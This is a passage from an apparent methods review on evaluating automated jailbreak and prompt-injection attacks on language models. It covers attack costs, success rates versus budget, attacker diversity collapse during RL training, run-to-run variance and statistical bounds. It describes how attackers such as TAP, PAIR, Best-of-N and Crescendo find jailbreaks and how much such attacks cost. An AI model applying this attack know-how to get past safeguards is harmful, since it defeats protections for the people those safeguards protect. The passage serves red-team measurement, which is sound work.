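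Judges can also account for most of the money spent. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the judge accounted for 95% of the cost of attacking the cheaper models. Reaching a 50% success rate on GPT-4o mini cost less than $2, and reaching over 85% cost less than $50. These figures go out of date quickly as prices change, but they are easy to compare with what an attacker might gain.

The main measure in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is the amount of money an attacker would expect to spend before finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a field of harm. The estimate combines the price of a query, the success rate and the number of tests needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. It still assumes a particular way of searching. The main attacker screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully, and the leaderboard also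 gives the cost for an attacker that tests every candidate in full.

None of these axes measures work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, however much effort went into writing it. The same applies to trained attackers. SEMA's plans take little compute to run because Feng and colleagues had already run many simulated conversations during training. Leaving out this earlier work is reasonable if the threat is someone who downloads a finished attacker, but not if it is someone who must build one.

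The right axis depends on the question. For a hosted model whose provider suspends suspicious accounts, calls to the target are probably the scarcest resource. For an open model that the attacker runs privately, compute matters more. If testers publish how many turns, calls and tokens it took to reach the first success on each goal, readers can redraw the curve on any of these axes.

### Successes often come early

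In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco recorded the step at which each attack first succeeded. TAP, a tree search, had 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. PAIR's successes against Claude Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still concentrated in the first two steps. Both attacks refine single prompts, so the results concern repeated attempts, not turns in a conversation.

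Successes are concentrated in the first step, but less than it first appears. TAP could take only three steps, so an even spread would already put a third of the successes in the first, and each step tries several prompts. The judge panel confirmed only 393 successes for that attack, so the 477 counted here may include some that the panel rejected.

The hazard, which is the share of remaining goals that succeed at each step, is easier to interpret. TAP's first step succeeded on 3.2% of the 7,826 goals for Fable 5, and the next two steps each succeeded on about 1.5% of the goals that remained. Franco concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns. That seems right for these three steps, but they provide little evidence about a search of 50 steps.

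STING shows a similar pattern over strategies. Halving its budget from ten strategies to five lowered the AgentHarm score by only 9.4% on average. ADVERSA's four successes also came within two turns, but they are too few to be strong evidence. Jain and colleagues' benchmark is a clear exception, since most of its successes needed more than three rounds.

The hazard can fall even if the target does not become more resistant. Suppose half the goals have a 50% chance of success on each try and the other half have a 2% chance. The hazard is 26% on the first try and 5% on the fifth, because by then the attacker has already achieved most of the easy goals. The later part of the curve therefore mostly describes the hard ones.

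### Predicting success at larger budgets

Testers often want to know what would happen with 10,000 tries when they can run only 100. A flat curve does not reliably predict this. Against Target A, the last three strategies failed on every remaining goal. With 100 goals, that is 120 failures in a row on the 40 still unachieved. If those goals are equally hard and the strategies independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.5% per strategy (the 95% upper confidence limit). Fifty more strategies could then leave A's ASR at 60% or raise it to about 89%.

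Fitting a formula to the early part of the curve is also risky. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes the relationship between tries and success as a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tests a form of this law in which the share of goals still unachieved after N tries is proportional to N^(−ν), with ν fixed. Each doubling of N would then remove the same fraction of the remaining goals.

Biroli attacked small open models with 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, trying up to 10,000 random alterations of each. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the number of tries breaks through on 7% of the requests that had failed so far, and with an exponent of 2 it breaks through on 75%. Extending the early trend would therefore badly underestimate how often an attacker could succeed with many more tries.

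The far end of a measured curve can cause the opposite error. For P goals, the share still unachieved is

Sur(N) = (1/P) × Σ (1 − p_i)^N,

where p_i is the chance of success per try on goal *i*. Once N is well beyond 1 divided by the smallest p_i, nearly everything left in the sum comes from the hardest goal, and the curve falls exponentially. Earlier work had read this steep fall as a change in how the attack behaves. Biroli attributes it to the limited number of goals, and supports this by drawing smaller random subsets of the requests. The exponential fall began sooner in the smaller subsets, because each had an easier "hardest" goal.

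Suppose an attack on the hardest of 400 goals has a 1% chance of succeeding per try. After 1,000 tries per goal, the curve will be at nearly 100%. But for a request outside the test set with a 0.01% chance per try, all 1,000 tries would fail about 90% of the time. The measured curve is correct for those 400 goals but understates robustness on the wider range of harmful requests.

Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of request difficulty follows a bell curve. On two Qwen models, it was fitted on up to 100 alterations per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 alterations to within a factor of about 1.2. The method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which uses a Beta distribution, was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

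Such a fit depends heavily on the requests that never succeeded, which Biroli treats as censored. In a simpler fit that dropped the requests too hard to measure individually, the estimated typical chance of success per try on Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6% to 13%.

The success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. A human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge on one model were really harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. Under the stricter HarmBench classifier, the exponential fall had not begun by 10,000 tries, but the formula still predicted well.

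The formula also requires independent tries, so Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR. For the same reason, the formula doesn't apply to multi-turn attackers that remember their failures. To learn what such an attacker could do with ten times the budget, a tester would do better to run the longer attack on a random sample of the goals it has not yet achieved.

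## Which attack strategies are tried and which are missed

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the target is robust, that the attacker is weak, or that the attacker kept trying the same strategy. Suppose that for each harmful goal, 10% of the possible strategies always work on a target and the rest never do. An attacker that picks a new strategy at random for each of ten tries succeeds on 65% of goals, while one that picks a strategy at random and repeats it ten times succeeds on 10%. Both have a 10% chance of success on the first try, so a test with one try per goal would not tell them apart.

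Coverage is the range of distinct strategies an attacker tries, out of those that might work. Mode collapse occurs when an attacker writes near-copies of a few attacks. An attacker that follows instructions can be narrow because its designers gave it only one approach, as in Crescendo. Training an attacker in the usual way also tends to make it narrower.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

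Like SEMA, many trained attackers learn by comparing attacks on the same goal. Each attack's adjustment is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of 16 attacks succeed, both of which present the request as fiction. Each success gets an adjustment of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. Training then makes attacks framed as fiction more likely and the others less likely, including any that failed only because of clumsy wording. If all 16 attacks succeed, every adjustment is zero, so training does not restore the lost variety.

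*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together and reported that the attacker's messages became less diverse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced the effect with other models. In the second study, the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 single-message attacks for each of 96 goals and learned from the results. After every second attacker update, the defender, Phi-4-mini, learned to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs included 24 attacker updates.

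To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the cosine distance between two lists measures how much the attacks differ. The table compares the untrained attacker with the final one and gives each one's success against the original defender.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
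|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between attacks on one goal | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Goals achieved by the first attack | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Goals achieved by any of eight attacks | 15% → 100% | 23% → 100% | 19% → 100% |
| Mean attack length in characters | 217 → 410 | 222 → 258 | 209 → 431 |

The attacks lost 36% to 40% of their original spread while their success rates rose steeply, so a tester who tracked only success would have missed the narrowing. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes over the first three updates to 63% over the last three. The shift was uneven, however, and in the final update of Run 3 no single kind of attack accounted for more than about a third of successes.

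Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from length, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 33%. He also decided when to stop training after seeing that diversity had fallen well below its starting level in all three runs, so the final figures may look slightly worse than they would have under a fixed schedule. The drop is still large and consistent enough to be convincing for single-message attacks, but the study did not test conversations.

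### Where the narrowing starts

The defender's learning apparently delayed the attacker's loss of diversity but did not cause it. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a fixed defender to test whether attackers narrow because the defender learns to refuse more kinds of attack, leaving them fewer options. After 12 updates, this attacker retained only 50% of its original spread, compared with 89% for an attacker facing a learning defender. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Halving the attacker's learning rate also slowed the loss, leaving 71% of the spread at the end.

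The reward for success is a more likely cause. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same goals. This was true at the first update, so learning from successes pulled the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks from the start.

In the last four updates against the learning defender, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. Training had largely eliminated approaches that worked about half the time because another worked slightly more often. This is a serious problem for measurement because the target was still vulnerable to the other approaches, but the attacker had almost stopped testing them.

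The causal explanation remains tentative because Tava did not change the reward. He also ran each version only once, and the two main versions already differed noticeably after two updates, before their set-ups differed.

Training had a weaker effect in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), where successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3-8B were only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also wrote more diverse attacks. The instructions for each attack included a specific example of the harm and a suggested disguise, and these varied widely, whereas Tava's instructions contained no strategies. Varied instructions may therefore protect an attacker from collapse, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

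Padmakumar and colleagues also rewarded diversity directly. This sometimes improved both success and diversity on new kinds of goals, but other times training became unstable and produced a very poor attacker.

### Separating the strategy from the goal

Embedding distance mostly reflects the subject of an attack, which limits its value as the measure behind a diversity reward. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write attacks for 50 goals using various known strategies. In one comparison, the average similarity between two attacks was 0.72 when they shared a goal and strategy, 0.65 when only the strategy differed, and 0.35 when only the goal differed. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing the goal always affected similarity at least twice as much as changing the strategy.

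Tava avoided most of this problem by comparing only attacks on the same goal. Even then, most of the distance between two attacks may come from something other than strategy. In Song and colleagues' example, attacks with the same goal and strategy were 0.28 apart, compared with 0.35 for attacks with the same goal but different strategies.

CoFiBreak is a multi-turn attacker that, like SEMA, writes the whole conversation in advance. Song and colleagues trained it with SEMA's reward for success plus a diversity reward at two levels. At the coarse level, a judge labels each message with any of seven broad strategies, such as gradual escalation or role-play. The reward for a conversation is

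R = −Σ p_k log p̄_k − α × (−Σ p_k log p_k),

where p_k is strategy *k*'s share of the labels in that conversation and p̄_k is its average share in the group. The first term is large when a conversation uses strategies that the rest of the group neglects. The second, with α = 0.3, slightly favours conversations that concentrate on a few strategies. If the group's average is 80% role-play and 20% escalation, a conversation that uses only escalation gets a reward of 1.61, and one that uses only role-play gets 0.22.

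The fine level rewards differences in persona, framing and format. Song and colleagues first transform the embeddings so that a linear model can no longer predict an attack's goal from them. The reward then depends on the attack's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group and from similar attacks earlier in training.

An attack must already work reasonably well to earn either diversity reward. In a smaller test on 30 goals, lowering this success threshold to zero raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but reduced first-try success from 67% to 41%. With the threshold in place, removing the fine reward lowered diversity to 0.18, and removing the coarse reward lowered it to 0.24. These results support Tava's explanation because the researchers changed the reward in this test, and the variety of attacks changed with it.

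### What a wider search finds

A larger sample of successful attacks will usually contain more strategies, so Song and colleagues compared samples of equal size using rarefaction, a method from ecology. They labelled successful attacks using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies that had not been used in training. For the same number of successes on HarmBench goals, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6, and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

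The targets also had different weak points. The most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini was to hide the request in a fictional context. For the other two models, it was to draw out instructions step by step. Since all three targets received the same attacks, these differences come from the targets. An attacker that relied on fictional contexts would probably make GPT-5-mini look less robust than the others.

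The choice of attacker changed how two of the targets compared. The table shows the share of goals on which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

| Goals | Target | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| AdvBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| AdvBench | GPT-5-mini | 26.9% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| HarmBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.5% | 52.8% |
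| HarmBench | GPT-5-mini | 23.3% | 35.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini look about equally robust against SEMA, but Claude fails much more often against CoFiBreak on both sets of goals. A test on Llama, the model both attackers trained against, would have shown almost no difference between the two attackers.

The HarmBench results are the better evidence, since most of the AdvBench goals were also used in training. Song and colleagues compared one trained version of each attacker, and two training runs can turn out differently by chance, so it is also unclear how much of the difference comes from diversity. CoFiBreak's lower score against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench shows that a more diverse attacker is not always stronger.

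### New wording for the same strategy

An attacker can also satisfy a diversity reward without trying a new strategy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Fair ASR*) studied two trained attackers for prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both were already trained with measures to encourage varied text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker met this demand by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy.

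He et al. tested for this kind of repetition by having a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the target from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method called dictionary learning then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model rated how completely those strategies explained attacks from a separate source, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

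This score should rise during training if an attacker keeps discovering useful strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with one target and 0.35 with another, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE's attacker, which is rewarded for successes that its current list of strategies explains poorly, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The unseen attacks all came from one family, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the attackers cover other kinds of prompt injection.

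Narrow attacks may also be poor training material for defences. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after the model was trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most effective of three new attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on RL-Hammer's attacks gave better protection in three of four comparisons. But each comparison used only 40 tasks. The other differences were only one or two tasks, and even the largest could be due to chance.

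### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding spread | The average distance between attacks | A new strategy in similar words, or an old strategy in new words |
| Strategy labels | The number or mix of named strategies | Strategies that are not on the list, and repetition within a label |
| Match to known attacks | How well the attacker's strategies explain attacks from elsewhere | Strategies that nobody has collected yet |

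Embedding spread takes the fewest resources of the three and needs no list of strategies, but its results depend heavily on whether researchers remove information about the goal. On AdvBench, GOAT's attacks on the same goal had a slightly larger spread than TROJail's, at 0.27 against 0.24. After Song and colleagues removed the information about the goal, TROJail's spread was much larger than GOAT's, at 0.35 against 0.22.

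Labels are easier to interpret, but broad ones can hide repetition. In one of Tava's earlier runs, attacks with the same goal and label became more similar during training, with their average distance falling from 0.21 to 0.13. The labels alone suggested greater diversity, because the mix of seven broad strategies became more even. A list of 397 strategies would probably reveal more of this repetition, but finer labels are harder to assign reliably.

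PIPETTE's score comes closest to measuring whether an attacker has found the strategies that other attackers use. PISmith's score sometimes fell as its collection of attacks grew, which could not happen if the score simply counted the strategies found. He et al. suggest that many copies of the same strategy may have crowded out others when the method built its list.

None of these measures can show what share of a target's weaknesses an attacker has found, because nobody has a complete list of those weaknesses. It seems best to report at least two of these measures, ideally a fine-grained strategy count at a fixed number of successes and an embedding measure that removes the goal.

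### Does an attacker need a list of strategies?

An attacker may succeed on many goals without an explicit set of strategies. Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo's message generator, which always follows one strategy, with X-Teaming's, which followed a different pre-written strategy in each run. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The researchers relied on random sampling at a raised temperature of 1.2 to vary Crescendo's conversations.

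Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more gradually as it worked through its strategies, but eventually reached a similar rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random sampling from a fixed strategy can cover the space of attacks effectively, and that conversation quality matters more than the number of named strategies.

Song and colleagues' measurements offer some support. With information about the goal removed, Crescendo's attacks on AdvBench were more diverse than X-Teaming's (0.26 against 0.21), so one broad strategy can evidently produce many different conversations.

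However, two attackers can succeed equally often on the same goals by exploiting different weaknesses. When both have an ASR near the maximum, it can't be used to tell them apart. In Tava's first study, all three attackers achieved every goal within eight tries even though their attacks had become much more alike. Crescendo's generator was also the stronger of the two in single runs, so X-Teaming may have caught up because its strategies were more varied. To test this, a tester could give X-Teaming's generator one strategy and sample from it repeatedly.

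The result also applies to instruction-following attackers, whose underlying models have not been trained to repeat what works. Sampling from an attacker that has collapsed onto a few strategies would probably add much less.

Repeated sampling from a good strategy may be enough for a tester who only wants to know whether a target can be made to produce a harmful answer. A developer who wants to fix the target's weaknesses, or compare them with another model's, also needs to know which strategies succeeded.

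### Reporting success across variants

Even a single named attack can be run in many ways, with different instructions, numbers of rounds or encodings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should list the variants they tested, give the ASR for each, and add two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

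It is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of goals on which at least one variant succeeded.

PAIR was tested on 100 HarmBench goals in nine variants, which combined three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Against Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 69% of goals. The average across variants was 39.7%, which is 42.5% lower than the best (a VSM of 0.425). At least one variant succeeded on 88 of the goals (a UC of 88%), including 19 that the best variant missed.

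Maple and colleagues respond to the objection that the best ASR already shows what a capable attacker can do. They argue that a real attacker can try several variants, and that a defender who fixes only the weaknesses exposed by the best one will leave others open. This is a good argument for UC. Their proposal also takes little extra work, since many researchers already run several variants to choose the one they report.

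VSM is harder to interpret because a researcher could raise it by adding weak variants or lower it by leaving them out. Six of the nine PAIR variants had fewer than the maximum three rounds, so they differed from the others partly in having a smaller budget. The three variants with all three rounds had an average ASR of 59%, which gives a VSM of only 0.145.

UC has a related problem, because each set of instructions is also another try. At three rounds, the three sets succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of goals, and together they succeeded on 88%. Running the best set three times would have succeeded on between 69% and 97%, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty. The 88% could therefore come from different instructions exposing different weaknesses, from repetition, or from both. A tester who reports UC should also run the best set as many times as there are sets, and attribute only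 the difference between the two results to variety.

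## How much results vary from run to run

The same attacker can get a different success rate each time it runs, even if the tester changes nothing. *AMT-X* reports three runs with identical settings, each on seven goals against six targets. Under its strict checklist, 28 of the 42 attacks fully succeeded in one run, 29 in another and 33 in the last, so the success rate ranged from 66.7% to 78.6%.

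A spread of 12 points is large enough to create a false finding. In another test, the researchers stopped the attacker before its final phase, and 71.4% of attacks fully succeeded. The three complete runs also averaged 71.4%, so the final phase may add nothing. The researchers compared the shortened attack with the best complete run, which reached 78.6%, so they warn that the seven-point difference is an upper limit on what the final phase adds.

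### Chance in the attacker, target and judge

Language models sample their wording, so the attacker, the target and the judge can all behave differently on a second run. Training also adds randomness. Tava's three training runs used the same recipe, but the attackers' success rates during training were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%, partly because each attacker faced a defender that was also learning.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured run-to-run variation without an attacker. The study sent 876 plain harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6%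 at temperature 1.0.

The judge caused some of these changes. For Qwen 2.5, 81 requests changed label at a temperature of zero, at least nine of them because of the judge alone. Label stability also depended on the subject of the request. On Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, but none of those about self-harm did. A list of goals with many borderline requests will therefore give less repeatable results than one with only clear-cut harms.

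### Why small differences grow over a conversation

Hosted models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the likeliest token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token is likeliest. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

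Caching can have the same effect. A server often saves the results of processing the start of a conversation and reuses them at the next turn. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this alone can change a model's output in multi-turn tasks. With the cache off and requests sent one at a time, repeated runs produced identical tokens.

Once one token differs between two runs, every later token has a different context. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared pairs of runs by coding agents. For one model, the paired runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at a temperature of zero.

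Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give an upper limit on how often two complete runs can match:

P(two runs agree on all L decisions) ≤ k^L,

where L is the number of sampled decisions and k, which is below 1, is the largest chance that any one of them recurs. With k = 0.99, the limit is 90% for ten decisions, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. A ten-turn conversation with 100-token messages and 400-token replies has 5,000 tokens. If each token had a 99.9% chance of recurring, two runs would still match throughout less than 1% of the time.

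Noumi and colleagues conclude that removing sampled decisions helps far more than lowering the temperature. In the formula, however, reducing the number of sampled decisions and raising k can help about equally. With k = 0.98 and 100 decisions, the limit is 13%, and either halving the number of decisions or raising k to 0.99 brings it to about 37%. Removing decisions is still more dependable, because a lower temperature may raise k only slightly, while a decision made by a fixed rule always recurs.

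The formula gives an upper limit on how often the *wording* matches. Two conversations can differ from the first sentence onward and both succeed, so success rates are much more stable than transcripts.

### Repeated runs against AI agents

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that handle a user's payments and messages. The attacker, GPT-5.4, poses as someone the user might trust, such as a relative, and tries to obtain money or passwords. To check stability, the researchers ran two groups of tasks three times against each of three targets. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across the three runs averaged 7.1 points and ranged from 0 to 11.5.

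These figures come from small groups of tasks. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent only with ten tasks in one group and six in the other, so a single task changes a run's success rate by 10 or 17 percentage points. If individual tasks vary as much in the full set of 160 Chinese tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be only about two points. The overall scores are therefore probably fairly repeatable, as He and colleagues maintain, but the scores for small groups are not. The standard deviation of zero came from a target against which the attacker succeeded on two of six tasks in every run, which is weak evidence of stability.

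He and colleagues attribute all the variation to the attacker, but the target is also a language model, and this experiment cannot separate the variation due to each.

### Repeated runs against a fixed target

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, removed variation in the target by using a server with three deliberately weak services instead of a language model. Four models each attacked it 100 times with the same instructions, and a run counted as a full success if the attacker broke into all three services.

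| Attacker | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval | Most common other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | Service errors cut the run short (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | Ran out of steps (23) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% | Declared the task finished too soon (52) |

The server had the same weaknesses every time, so a single run with GPT-4o-mini would have been little better than a coin toss at detecting them. GPT-4o-mini also followed 98 different sequences of attack stages in 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini. When the target is also a language model, its variation adds to the attacker's.

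The results for Claude had a different problem, because the program had labelled nearly every kind of failed call to Claude as a refusal. An early draft reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs, based on 91 of these labels. When Erdem checked the logs, all 91 responses contained the same message, saying that the provider's servers were overloaded. They had arrived after about half a second, while real responses took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had worked normally for four steps before the error appeared.

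The errors also looked like a change in the model's behaviour. Claude broke into one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, a decline Erdem attributes to the overload. Claude's rank depends on how the tester treats runs with errors. Across all runs, Claude succeeded 61% of the time, well behind Gemini. Excluding the 42 runs with at least one service error, it succeeded in all 58 that remained, which would put it first. Neither comparison is fair, because the program ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 and the other models at 0.3.

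Counting failed calls as failed attacks makes the target model look safer. Noumi and colleagues warn of the same bias when a judge cannot score a reply and the program records a failed attack. They argue that this happens most with the most evasive and severe replies. The program should retry failed calls and put unscored replies in their own category.

### Changes to hosted models

A provider can also change a model between two tests without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

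Multi-turn test results can change a great deal over time, even under the same model name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A dated version name reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour changed, although the provider says it never updates the weights behind a given name. One component of the bias halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change.

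The attacker can change too. Partway through Noumi and colleagues' project, the provider of their attacker model changed its safety filter, and the model began refusing tasks it had done the week before. A tester who missed this might have concluded that the target had become safer. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a small, fixed set of checks at the start of each campaign to catch such changes.

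### Confidence intervals and the choice of goals

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a success rate. For x successes in n independent trials, with p = x/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*ADVERSA* reports a total of four successes in 15 conversations, which gives an interval of about 11% to 52% for the success rate. With 159 goals and a success rate of 50%, the interval is about 8 points either way. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of goals, has a margin of error of about 11 points.

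These intervals treat the goals as a random sample from a wider population. Rerunning an attacker on the same goals measures something narrower. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two using the law of total variance. If goal *i* has a chance p_i of success, then

total variance = variance of p_i between goals + average of p_i(1 − p_i) within goals.

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success on half the goals and a 10% chance on the rest. The variance is 0.16 between goals and 0.09 within goals. With 100 goals, the success rate will have a standard deviation of three percentage points if the tester reruns the same goals, and five if each run uses a new sample. If the attacker always succeeded on half the goals and never on the others, reruns would all give the same success rate, but the standard deviation across new samples would still be five points.

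Real tests have both kinds of variance. Repeated runs in *SEA* varied about half as much as they would have if all tasks in a group had been equally difficult, which suggests that the tasks differed considerably in difficulty. In such cases, adding goals usually helps more than repeating them. In the example above, running each goal five times lowers the total standard deviation from 5.0 to 4.2 points, while doubling the number of goals lowers it to 3.5 with far fewer runs.

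Which standard deviation to report depends on the quantity being estimated. In a report for NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer who cares only about 159 particular goals can ignore the variance between them, but anyone drawing conclusions about harmful requests in general has to account for it. Keller and colleagues also show how mixed models, a type of regression, can estimate each question's difficulty and split the variance into its sources.

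### Comparing two attackers on the same goals

Some goals are hard for every attacker, so comparing two attackers goal by goal removes part of the noise. In Wang's example with 164 programming questions, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, and about 8 points if it compares them question by question. Averaging over many answers per question as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

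Pairing reduces the margin of error more when the two attackers succeed on similar sets of goals. In Dou and Yang's test on 200 goals, letting the Auditor control the conversation made X-Teaming succeed on 47 goals it had otherwise failed and fail on 25 it had otherwise achieved. The improvement was 11 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points when paired and 9 when unpaired. If X-Teaming had gained 24 goals and lost two, the improvement would have been the same, but the paired margin would have been about 5 points.

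McNemar's test uses only the 72 goals on which the results differ. If the Auditor made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 25 would occur about 1% of the time. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of software repair, points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed and does not show how much a repeated run would differ. Two runs of the original X-Teaming would probably have differed on some of those 72 goals, and a second run would show how many.

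The test also assumes that chance affects each goal separately. An overloaded server or a silent update can shift a whole run, and the shift would look like an effect of the attacker. Erdem's four models ran one after another, so the overload affected only Claude. Alternating between attackers would have spread the overload more evenly.

### What zero successes rule out

As in the any-of-K formula, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

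p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an attacker succeeds on none of 159 goals, that rules out success rates above about 1.9%. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur (2026) puts the limit at 0.57% in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. She also calculates how often a test would find no successes at various true success rates.

| True success rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
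|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Zero successful attacks across a few hundred goals is good evidence against a 1% success rate, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

Trials are easy to overcount. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign is one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the earlier ones. If an attacker makes 200 calls to the target for each of 159 goals and never succeeds, there are 159 trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is 1.9% per campaign. Counting all 31,800 calls as trials would give a limit of 0.009%, which is far too low.

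Similar goals also add less information than unrelated ones. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of goals in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. STING's 176 instances were 44 behaviours, each worded four ways. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 70 independent trials, and the upper limit on the success rate when no attack succeeds would rise from 1.7% to roughly 4%.

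A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the attacker would fail, or succeed, against almost any model. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failure then divides the odds that the target is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to be vulnerable.

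### Repeating, replaying and reproducing

"Reproducible" can describe three different checks, which need different records.

| Check | What the tester does | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Runs everything again and expects identical text | Model weights, software, hardware, instructions, seeds, temperatures, and batching and cache settings |
| Replay | Scores the saved replies again, or resends the saved messages | Every message and reply, including deleted ones, the history the target saw at each turn, and the judge's instructions and verdicts |
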